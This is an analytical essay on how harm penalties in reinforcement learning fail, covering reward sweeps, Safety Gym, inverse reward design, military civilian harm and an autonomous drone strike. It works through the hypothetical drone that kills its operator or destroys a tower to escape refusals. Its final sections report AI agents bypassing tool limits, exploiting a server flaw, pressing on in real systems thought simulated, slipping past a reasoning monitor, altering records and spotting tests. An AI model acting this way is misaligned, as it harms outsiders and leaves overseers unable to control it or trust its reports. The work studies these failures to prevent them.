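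Nobody seems to have repeated the audit, but checking any reward with public numbers takes only a few minutes. Newer rewards do little better. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 for reaching the goal and, in training, draws the basic collision penalty at random between 0 and 3. The table ignores smaller terms and assumes that a crash ends the trip.

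| Reward function | Driving beats parking if fewer trips than this end in a crash |
|---|---|
| The example above, 10 km trip | 9.5% |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 57% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, hitting a vehicle | 71% |
| The same, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 63% |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, collision at very low speed | 25% to 100%, depending on the draw |

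In the first of these papers, a crash doesn't end the trip. A car that hits something and still reaches its goal finishes with a reward of 0.25, more than it would get for staying parked. A separate harm limit could restrain a car trained on any of these rewards, so the table's assessments apply only to the rewards.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) partly fixes the crash-halfway problem. It scores driving in 3.2-second chunks, and a collision replaces the whole chunk's reward with −5. The car gets no credit for the progress it made in that chunk before the impact, but it keeps the credit for earlier chunks.

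Random weights, as in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, are there to create variety. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw the collision weight between 0 and 1, and their network receives most such weights as inputs. Training therefore fills the simulated roads with both reckless and careful drivers. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, and hitting another vehicle at 15 m/s costs 2.5 times the weight. At a weight of 0.1 a collision cancels one waypoint, and at 1 it cancels ten. Anyone who deployed such a network would have to choose which of these drivers to put on the road, and even the most careful would trade a collision for ten waypoints. (At weights of 0.5 and above, a collision also ends the run, so the car loses whatever it would have earned afterwards.)

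### SafeLife

The indifference point describes what a perfectly trained agent would do. Researchers find out what real agents do by running a sweep, in which they train the same agent many times with different penalty weights.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a grid world in which coloured cells live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so one careless step can set off a chain of changes. The agent has to remove red cells or create new cells in marked places, then leave. Green patterns have nothing to do with the task and break easily. In some levels, a generator also keeps producing yellow cells at random. During training, the agent loses λ reward for every cell that differs from its state at the start of the level and gets λ back if it restores the cell.

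The table gives results for removing red cells, averaged over 100 levels that each agent played ten times. Task completion and disturbance both run from 0 to about 1. The yellow score is about 0.1 even if the agent does nothing, because the yellow cells change by themselves.

| Weight λ | Static level: task done | Static level: green disturbed | With generator: task done | With generator: green disturbed | With generator: yellow disturbed |
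|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the static levels, a weight of 1 seems worthwhile, since it reduced damage to the green patterns by 30% and task performance by 8%. In levels with a generator, the same weight reduced the agent's performance by more than half. Raising a penalty on the wrong quantity can also increase harm. With a weight of 0.5, the agent became far more destructive towards the yellow cells. Each new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agent destroyed them, much as the agent in the sushi restaurant took the customer's food.

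In a third task, the agent only had to find the exit. It got out in 64% of attempts without a penalty but in only 6.7% with λ at 0.1, where it also disturbed slightly more green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley tested one trained agent per weight, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the drop from 64% to 6.7% is too large to attribute to luck.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* tests a wider range of penalty weights in the same game. Its combined score gives 75 points for completing the task, up to 25 for speed and −200 for maximum side effects, so disturbing 37.5% of the patterns cancels the points for completing the task. When the agents had to create patterns, they all scored below the zero that an agent would get for doing nothing. When they had to remove patterns, the weight hardly mattered until it reached about 0.35. Performance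 then dropped quickly, but side effects fell to near zero only at higher weights, so there was a range in which the agents were bad at the task and still did damage.

For the exit task, Weights & Biases also varied the discount factor, expecting a higher one to help agents find distant exits, but it had only a weak effect on the score. The penalty weight mattered much more, but no combination produced an agent that reliably walked through the yellow patterns, which regrow, and spared the green ones. A larger weight gives an agent a stronger incentive to tell the two apart without showing it how to do so.

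### Fixed and adjusted weights in Safety Gym

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran five methods three times each on 18 tasks from Safety Gym, which was built to compare agents with and without limits on harm. Three of the methods had a limit on harm and two did not. Compared with PPO, a standard algorithm, the two methods that used a Lagrange multiplier removed 97% and 98% of the harm above the limit but kept only 24% and 33% of the reward. A third method, which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update, removed 41% of the excess harm and kept 78% of the reward.

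Ray and colleagues argue against fixed penalties. They say that too small a weight produces an unsafe agent, and too large a weight may produce one that learns nothing. However, the benchmark includes no agents with a fixed penalty.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) supply the missing comparison in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later suite of the same kind. In four of them a robot moves among hazards, and in the other four it runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. They trained agents with 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, ten times for each weight and task. They used the resulting curves to find the best weight for each of two harm limits per task, then compared it with the plain and PID multipliers.

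| Method | Limits met on average, out of 16 | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 9 | 27% |
| Plain multiplier | 12 | 11% |
| PID multiplier | 9 | 175% |

Choosing the fixed weight took 250 training runs per task, yet it still exceeded seven limits. It could also be too cautious, as in one task where the average cost was 4.75 against a limit of 25. For a four-legged runner with the same limit, the fixed weight gave an average return of −2,602, compared with 3,387 for the plain multiplier, because results varied enormously from run to run. The plain multiplier does best in this comparison, but Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of PID and conclude that no method wins consistently. Averages also make all three methods look better than they are, since an agent that meets its limit on average over ten runs may break it in several.

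### How far the usable weight varies

A penalty weight that suits one task may not suit another. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the training signals so that a weight of 1 balances reward and harm in every task. Even then, the best weight for a limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 for pushing a box to 4.33 for pressing buttons. The best weight also changed within a task, rising from 0.73 to 2.24 for pushing the box when they tightened the limit from 25 to 10.

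Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found a wider range with a different kind of weight. Their agent has finished training. A separate part of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and the multiplier makes costly actions less likely:

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\,\hat c(a)}$$

If two actions are equally likely and only one has a predicted cost of 1, the agent takes the costly one 27% of the time at a penalty weight (λ) of 1 and 5% of the time at a weight of 3. Kwon and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments and looked for the largest weight before the agent lost more than 25% of its return. It was 1 in a grid world with a hidden goal, 10 in two other environments and 30 in the remaining two. They had scaled the costs in each environment by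 how much they vary, so differences in units don't explain why these weights differ.

In two of the environments, the agent sometimes broke its limit more often as the multiplier grew. Kwon and colleagues prove that a larger multiplier never raises the predicted cost of the next action in a given situation. But that prediction covers only one step, and avoiding a small cost now can lead the agent into a worse situation later. With a simulated four-legged robot, an adjustable multiplier lowered the share of runs over the limit from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess rose from 1.56 to 2.23. Having fewer but larger violations is a worse result if a large violation means a serious injury.

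An agent's behavior is less sensitive to the penalty weight when the penalty applies only to the excess over a limit. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, square that excess to train agents that explore widely within a constraint, and report that the penalty works across a range of weights in a grid world. At its crossing, the delivery robot gives up 1,111 in reward for each injury it avoids, so a squared penalty with weight w leaves it 555/w injuries per trip over the limit, unless always crossing would exceed the limit by less than that. Doubling the weight halves the overshoot, whereas under an ordinary penalty the robot switches from always crossing to never crossing when the weight passes 1,111. Wolf and colleagues weren't studying harm to people, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the constraint limits.

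### Agents that learn to stand still

With a high enough weight, many agents stop doing the task. In SafeLife's static levels, agents that had to create patterns took an average of 499 steps without a penalty and 980 with a weight of 1.5, close to the game's limit of 1,000.

An agent may stand still because that is the best policy for the reward, or because it stopped exploring before it learned to do the task safely. If a car earns 10 for a trip and loses 100 for a collision, a beginner that crashes on one trip in five loses points on average, so it does better by staying parked. With enough practice to cut crashes to one trip in a hundred, it would average about +9, but a parked car gets no practice. To tell the two cases apart, the designer can score a competent driver, human or scripted, with the same reward. If the competent driver scores higher than the parked car, the weight is fine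 and the agent hasn't learned to drive well enough. If not, more training won't get the car moving, and the designer has to lower the weight, make the task safer or accept that the car shouldn't drive.

Some designers penalize the car for standing still. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts 0.1 from the reward at every step for this purpose and 200 for a collision, so standing still for 2,000 steps loses as much reward as a crash. If a crash ended the run, a car facing a longer wait would score higher by crashing at once. The per-step penalty is small enough to be harmless on short runs, but it reduces the effective penalty for a collision, so a designer who adds it should recalculate the indifference point.

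Robots in crowds freeze for another reason, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. A robot that predicts each pedestrian's path separately, without allowing for people making way, judges every route through a dense crowd to be dangerous, so it stops or makes pointless detours. Suppose it sees ten people ahead and gives each one a 5% chance of being hit. It then estimates about a 40% chance of hitting someone, although the real risk may be far below 1% because people step aside. If crossing the square is worth 10, the robot moves only if the penalty weight is below about 25. A designer could lower the weight enough to get it moving, but the robot would then also accept a 40% risk in places where its estimate was right. The robot instead needs a better model of how people respond to it.

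### Raising the weight gradually

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it as the car improves, until it reaches the value the designer believes is correct. The earlier values are only a form of shaping. Once the weight reaches its final value, the best policy is the same as if that weight had applied from the beginning.

For the 10 km trip, a car that crashes on a share c of its trips does better by driving than by staying parked if the penalty is below

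$$5+\frac{10\,(1-c)}{c}$$

That gives a ceiling of 15 for a car that crashes on half its trips, 45 for one that crashes on a fifth and 995 for one that crashes on a hundredth. The car keeps practising as long as the schedule keeps the penalty below this ceiling. The last increases are the hardest, because driving with a penalty of a million is worthwhile only if the car crashes on no more than about one trip in 100,000, and by then it has hardly any crashes left to learn from.

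SafeLife gives reason not to expect too much from raising the penalty slowly during training. Wainwright and Eckersley did this, and their agents still gave up at the higher weights. They didn't run the same agents with the full penalty from the start, so the schedule may have helped somewhat. A fixed schedule also raises the weight whether or not the agent has improved. A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero does better here because it rises only while the agent exceeds its limit.

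Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, adjust the weights at every step, according to how close a walking robot comes to tipping over. With x as a cautious estimate of its tilt and τ as the largest tilt allowed, the penalty's share of the total weight is

$$\Delta=\min\{(x/\tau)^2,\;1\}$$

and forward speed gets the rest. (With several kinds of tilt, their squares add up.) At half the allowed tilt, the penalty gets a quarter of the weight. At the limit it gets all of it, and speed counts for nothing until the robot has steadied itself.

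In simulation, a 60 kg four-legged robot trained this way reached 0.6 m/s and exceeded its tilt limit once in 50,000 steps. With a fixed penalty that the researchers tuned by search, it stayed within the limit almost all the time but reached only about 0.3 m/s. In each of five trials, a real robot of the same model then learned to walk in about an hour without falling. These results are good evidence that a weight that responds to danger can outperform a well-tuned constant one. But the method couldn't guarantee that a less stable hopping robot would never fall.

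Tilt is a convenient measure because it grows before the robot falls, so the weight can be adjusted in time. A count of injured pedestrians stays at zero until someone gets hurt. To protect bystanders this way, a designer would need a measure that gives warning, such as the predicted time to a collision. The method also doesn't yet handle limits that concern the robot's surroundings. A schedule that starts low gives little protection early in training. That is fine in a simulator, but a robot that learns among people would need another safeguard during that period.

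### Reading a trade-off curve

A sweep of the penalty weight produces a set of agents, each with its own return and amount of harm. Plotting return against harm, and keeping only the agents that no other agent beats on both, gives a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. This curve is the most useful result of a sweep because people can discuss points on it without knowing what a particular penalty weight means.

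A fixed weight can't reach every point on such a curve. Suppose a delivery company can choose among three policies, with figures per thousand trips:

| Policy | Injuries | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 4 | 3,000 |
| Drive fast | 10 | 10,000 |

Driving slowly beats staying in the depot only if the penalty per injury is below 750, and it beats driving fast only if the penalty is above 1,167. No penalty meets both conditions, so no weight selects driving slowly. On a graph, a straight line from the depot policy to the fast policy passes above the slow policy, and a weighted sum can't select a point that lies below such a line. A weighted sum fails for the same reason in the speed example from Ramirez and colleagues, which uses cosine and sine.

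A harm limit of four injuries does allow the slow policy. But if the company can also choose at random, it can drive fast on 40% of days and stay in the depot on the rest. This averages four injuries and a reward of 4,000, which is higher than the slow policy's. Mixing fills in every dent in the curve, which is why there is no gap between weights and limits in the theory of constrained Markov decision processes. The mixture is still dangerous on the fast days, so a designer who prefers steady, moderate behaviour has to specify it, for example by limiting the harm on each day.

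Spoor and colleagues found a possible dent in the curve for a one-legged hopping robot. The curve climbs steeply up to a cost of about 25, flattens out, and climbs again above 300. They traced it using fixed weights, which should never produce a point inside a dent if training is perfect. But an average over ten runs can fall there even if hardly any single run does.

Designers should first look at the slope of the curve, which measures how much return the agent gives up for each unit of harm avoided. In Spoor and colleagues' task of reaching goals among hazards, tightening the harm limit from 25 to 10 cut the plain multiplier's return from 22.8 to 6.6, or about one point per unit of harm avoided. In their task of running in circles, the same change did not measurably reduce return. Where the curve is flat, a designer should move towards less harm, since the agent gives up almost no return.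 Ray and colleagues suggest that there is generally a level of safety beyond which further reductions in harm hardly matter. That may be true of brushing against a simulated hazard, but further reductions in injuries do matter.

A steep stretch of the curve may mean that the task can't be done without risk, or only that this algorithm hasn't learned how. When Spoor and colleagues switched to a different learning algorithm on one task, the curve changed shape and the trade-off got worse. A designer should therefore try to improve the whole curve with better training, better sensors or a safer route before accepting more injuries because of a steep stretch.

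The spread around each point also matters, because a company deploys one trained agent rather than the average of ten. On most curves, even the lowest level of harm is well above what people would accept on a street, and a point at zero harm is weak evidence of safety unless it is based on a very large number of trips.

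## How a penalty can fail in situations its designer did not foresee

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later said that the story was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

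This never happened, even in a simulator. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton later said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), which found no details of where the thought experiment came from.

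The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave. Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. This is reasonable, because the incentive follows from the scoring. Leike and colleagues' warehouse agent has the same incentive to bypass its operator.

### Why each patch moves the harm

Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, the operator refuses permission for four of them, and the drone treats silence as permission. Without that last assumption, the drone would gain nothing by destroying the tower. The table compares its score if it obeys with its score if it cuts itself off from the operator before the first order.

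| Scoring rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower | Fly out of radio range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for every site destroyed | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 60 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 50 for destroying the tower | 60 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Points only for approved sites, with silence as refusal | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trainers in the story first add a penalty for killing the operator, the obvious omission from the reward. But the drone attacks to gain 40 points from the four sites that the operator refused, which the reward counts as if the operator had agreed. Penalizing one way of collecting those points leaves the other ways open, and the drone needs only one with a penalty below 40. The last rule removes the 40 points, so the drone no longer gains anything by cutting off the operator.

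Even under the last rule, a drone that misled the operator into approving every site would score 100. The rule also doesn't replace a penalty for killing the operator, since a drone can hit its operator by accident.

The main approaches to harm would handle the story differently. A penalty for killing the operator works only while it exceeds what the drone gains by doing so. Fifty points are enough for four refusals, but with 40 refusals the drone would gain 400 points. A near-zero limit on expected injuries rules out the killing however many refusals there are, but it doesn't protect an unstaffed tower. The designer could instead limit the number of refused sites that the drone destroys, which covers every route in the table. Somebody would have to count those sites at the operator's end, where the refusals are on record even if the link fails.

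The War Zone asked why the drone would lose points for attacking its own side when geofencing or something similar could have made this impossible. The story already seems to prohibit the drone from attacking a missile site without approval, but oddly it needs no approval to attack its operator. Requiring approval for every use of force would prevent both attacks, though the drone could still fly out of radio range.

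A general penalty for side effects would cover the loss of the operator and the tower without the designer having to name them. It would also apply to the missile sites, and the drone would still attack if the penalty were less than 40 points. The most suitable version also penalises the agent for becoming able to do more, because a drone gains options when it escapes its operator's control.

### Rules that moved harm in real wars

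Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, draw on about 2,000 incidents analysed by CNA, some of which show harm shifting from one source to another after a rule change. Military forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints because a few had harmed civilians. This removed one of the few ways to warn drivers who hadn't noticed the checkpoint, and civilian harm rose overall. The artillery doctrine they examined has a similar flaw. It keeps the first rounds away from friendly troops, which makes sense where there are no civilians but can endanger them in a city. A reward with a large penalty for friendly fire and none for civilian harm would favour the same practice.

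Patching a rule sometimes works. In 2009, commanders in Afghanistan told their forces to limit air strikes on residential compounds. The forces took more care over compounds, but several strikes still hit gatherings of people outdoors. Later guidance covered those gatherings too, and civilian harm from air strikes fell.

The two cases probably differ in whether the harm served a purpose. The forces in Afghanistan gained nothing by hitting a gathering of civilians, so once the guidance mentioned gatherings, they had no reason to look for another way to do the same harm. In Hamilton's story the harm is a way to get points, and an agent that optimises for points will find another way. Before adding a penalty, a designer should therefore work out whether the agent gains from the harm. If it does, removing the gain is more reliable than penalising the method.

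### Reading the reward as evidence

Designers can also only patch a reward for harms that somebody has thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) suggests that the agent should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, instead of as the definition. The designer wrote the reward with certain situations in mind and made sure that it led to good behaviour in them. If the reward doesn't mention cyclists, the designer may be indifferent to them, or the simulator may simply have had none.

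To make this precise, describe each run by a list of features φ, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them. The designer writes the weights w̃ for a training world M̃, and φ̃ is the average list of features that those weights produce there. The probability that the designer's true weights are w is then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\varphi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

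P(w) is the probability the agent gave to the weights w before it saw the reward, and β is the designer's assumed skill at writing rewards. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer might have written instead. Without it, the formula would favour weights that make every possible run look good.

Suppose the real world contains lava and the training world doesn't. The number of lava cells in φ̃ is then zero, as it would be under any other reward the designer could have written. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the fraction, and the agent stays as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw the reward. It does learn something about grass, because the training world had grass that it could cross or avoid.

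The agent also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. If it maximised average reward, it would behave as if it knew the average weights were right. Suppose that crossing one cell of an unfamiliar surface saves four steps, each worth 1, and that the weight on that surface is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average weight is 0, so an agent that maximised average reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights and have the agent judge each step by the worst of them. Their agent would count the surface as −10 and walk round it. This method needs a zero point, because rewards have meaning only relative to one another. They got the best results when they set the reward for the average behaviour from training to zero.

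"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while the test maps were 5% lava. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, an agent that took the written reward literally could walk through the lava, while an agent using inverse reward design reliably avoided it. In another version, new cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the agent using inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

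In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers per cell whose values varied with the terrain. The inverse agent still avoided lava when the designer based the reward directly on those numbers. Every method did worse when a program first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the program was fairly likely to classify at least one lava cell as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious agent also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Their method needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and it assumes that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern.

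The inverse method also assumes that the behaviour in training was roughly what the designer wanted. If Hamilton's drone had never had the chance to attack a tower in training, the method would make it wary of attacking one later. But if the drone had killed its operator in training and the designer had kept the reward anyway, the formula would count the killing as evidence of what the designer wanted. The method therefore helps with harms that were missing from the training world, but not with harms the designer overlooked there.

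Later work mostly gets more information from the designer. Ratner and colleagues (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment, then infer one reward that explains them all. In their user studies, this was faster and easier than writing a single reward for all the environments. Mindermann and colleagues (2018) have the agent ask the designer to compare possible rewards, which worked substantially better in new environments than the original method. He and Dragan (2021) search for environments in which the current reward is likely to fail and show them to the designer, who can revise the reward. This last approach seems the most useful for harm to people, because it finds situations the designer hadn't thought of, while there is still time to change the reward.

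### Harm that the system does not recognise

If a system calculates its penalty from what it perceives, the penalty applies only to harm that the system recognises. The program that mistook lava for a target is an example.

Suppose the delivery robot sees a shape lying in its path that is either an empty box or a person. Driving on gains 10, and injuring someone incurs a penalty of 1,000, so the robot should drive on only if the probability of a person is below 1%. Its camera software labels 99.5% of boxes and 99.5% of people correctly. The company tests it on equal numbers of each and finds that 0.5% of the shapes labelled "box" are really people. The robot uses this figure everywhere, so it drives over anything labelled "box".

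| Setting | Share of shapes that are people | Real risk when the label is "box" | Average result of driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's test | 50% | 0.5% | +5 |
| Ordinary street | 0.1% | 0.0005% | +10 |
| Street after an earthquake | 90% | 4.3% | −33 |

The software is equally accurate in all three settings, but after an earthquake so many of the shapes are people that even a small error rate creates a large risk. The robot drives on when it should stop, even though the penalty weight is correct.

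With a weight above 2,000, the robot would stop after the earthquake, but it would also stop for every empty box on an ordinary street. If the camera software passes on only the label "box", without a probability, the robot calculates an expected harm of zero, so no weight would make it stop.

Even when the robot greatly underestimates the risk, a penalty can still make it safer by giving it a reason to check. Suppose a second look takes time that lowers the result by 1, catches nine out of ten people the software labelled as boxes, and never mistakes a box for a person. The robot estimates that looking again raises the average result from 5 to about 8.5, so it looks again. After the earthquake, the second look raises the real average from −33 to about +4. This works only if the second look doesn't repeat the mistake of the first, as it might if bad lighting caused that mistake.

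Soldiers also sometimes gather more information before deciding whether to fire. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew moved to another position, saw that the two were children, and didn't fire.

### How civilians come to harm

Between 2006 and 2008, forces in Afghanistan tried several measures to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents kept rising. The forces assumed that civilians were hurt because they were near a genuine military target. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half of the incidents, the forces had instead mistaken the civilians themselves for the target.

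Some of these mistakes are misperceptions, in which ordinary appearance or behaviour looks threatening. At checkpoints, for example, soldiers shone green lasers to warn drivers to stop. Some drivers took green to mean go, and soldiers fired on them when they didn't stop. Others are misassociations, in which correct information about a real threat is applied to the wrong people, as when a surveillance team loses track of one vehicle and follows another by mistake.

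Even when the target was genuine, the forces mostly hadn't expected to harm civilians. Some civilians were inside buildings where no sensor could detect them, others walked into the area at the last moment, and in other cases a weapon missed or set off a second explosion.

| How the harm arises | What a penalty based on the system's own estimate would be |
|---|---|
| The system foresees harm near a genuine target | Roughly right |
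| It takes civilians for the target | Zero, and it may earn a reward as well |
| It doesn't see the civilians | Zero |
| The effects are larger than expected | Too small |

Most of the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed belong in the last three rows, so a heavier penalty for expected civilian harm would have changed little in them. Those cases involved soldiers, and a machine may make different mistakes. But there is no obvious reason why a machine would avoid these problems, and the robot in Tallinn made the same kind of mistake when it read a red light as green.

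A simulator can partly solve this problem because it records who was actually hurt. If designers base the training penalty on that record, the agent is penalised for harm it didn't recognise, and it can learn to hold back when a scene is ambiguous. This works only if the simulator reproduces the mistakes that the real sensors make, because an agent that always receives correct labels in training never learns how to handle wrong ones.

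To improve recognition, Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that alerts operators when someone walks into the area, when a scene has changed since the last estimate of civilian harm, when a tracked vehicle may have been swapped for another, or when a building carries a red cross or red crescent. They also observe that armed forces don't generally buy equipment to protect civilians.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

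On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone towards the station and its software then chose a target by itself. The drone's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall and scattered fragments over the area.

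The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), they found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, that none of the group was transmitting, and that small Nvidia computers inside held terrain images and code for recognising targets. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) repeats the newspaper's account, so these reports don't confirm it independently.

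If the account is right, the software's ability to recognise propane tanks did not protect the people near them. A harm penalty would have needed a way to detect people and an estimate of what the explosion would do if the drone fell short. Investigators have described the targets that the software could recognise, but have not said whether it took harm to anyone into account. The operators had also already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and no penalty in the software could have corrected that decision.

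Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that the operators chose a category of target and not a specific victim, which makes it hard to hold them responsible under laws that depend on intent. He wants binding obligations for states that use such weapons and liability for the companies that build them. For a designer, the operators' choice of a category also means that the last human judgement about bystanders came before launch, when nobody could know who would be there.

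### Language-model agents

Language models that browse the web and run programs often meet situations their developers did not foresee. Developers train them to avoid harm, sometimes with a separate cost model as in Safe RLHF, but can't list every website and obstacle the models will encounter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its model Claude did in some of these situations. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

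In the link-shortening case, as in the attack on the tower, a restriction blocked one route and the agent took another. The cases are similar only in behaviour, because Anthropic doesn't trace the model's workaround to a particular term in a reward.

A more serious set of incidents seems to involve misidentification. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four security exercises in which its models gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. They often reasoned that the systems they had reached were simulated. A model that believes this expects its actions to hurt nobody, so even a very strong aversion to harm won't restrain it.

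However, this was more than a simple mistake. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model changed its behavior little when it was made clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task. It also describes a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task, which it calls recklessness.

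Biased reasoning is a worse problem for a penalty's designer than random error. If the penalty is a weight multiplied by the agent's own estimate of harm, the agent can raise its score either by avoiding harm or by lowering its estimate, and a larger weight strengthens the incentive to do both. The harm signal therefore has to come from something the agent can't influence. Anthropic's investigation doesn't show that the bias arose this way, since it found no single cause and the bias did not increase over training. But it did find that one kind of monitor, which read the model's reasoning, missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that the systems were simulated.

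Training against a known failure may not prevent others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had misbehaved. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training situations were very different. Training on documents about the principles the model should follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

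These results suggest that an agent penalised for specific violations may learn to avoid only those violations, whereas training on the reasons carries over to more situations. This approach works for language models, which can learn from explanations, but not for a robot whose reward is a single number. It is also unclear how far the improvement extends. According to a later article on Anthropic's alignment blog, there has been substantial progress on the original tests, which involved blackmail, but agents in new scenarios altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. These failures may have existed all along without anyone testing for them.

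### Testing a penalty before use

A designer who adds a penalty should measure all the harms again, including those the penalty doesn't mention. After the ban on warning shots, a count of people injured by warning shots would have fallen to zero while total harm rose. The tests should also include situations in which the agent has a lot to gain from getting around the penalty. For Hamilton's drone, this means simulating an operator who often refuses to approve a site, because the drone would pass every test if the operator always approved.

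Kutasov and colleagues' separate audits suggest another test. The designer takes a list of known harms, writes penalties for a random half of them and counts how often the agent causes the other half. If the penalties don't reduce the harms in the other half, they are unlikely to help with harms nobody listed. If they do, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, since harms someone could list are probably more alike than harms no one foresaw.

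Designers can test for misidentification by hiding people from the agent's sensors or swapping labels, while the simulator keeps the true count of injuries. They should also vary how common people are, because the delivery robot's software passed its test and then failed after the earthquake, even though it was no less accurate.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models make decisions in 90 simulated crises, and counted the civilian targets they chose and the civilian casualties they would accept. All three models chose some civilian targets.

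A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, about tests that invited extreme misconduct such as attempted murder. The model often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations and chose not to report them in full. In the security exercises, by contrast, the models treated a real situation as a test. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks the harm is real may do damage when it mistakes a real situation for a test.

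More realistic tests reduce the first problem but can cause harm. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations after its October report. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like ordinary use. Anthropic says it did not anticipate the security incidents in its pre-release tests. None of those tests included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

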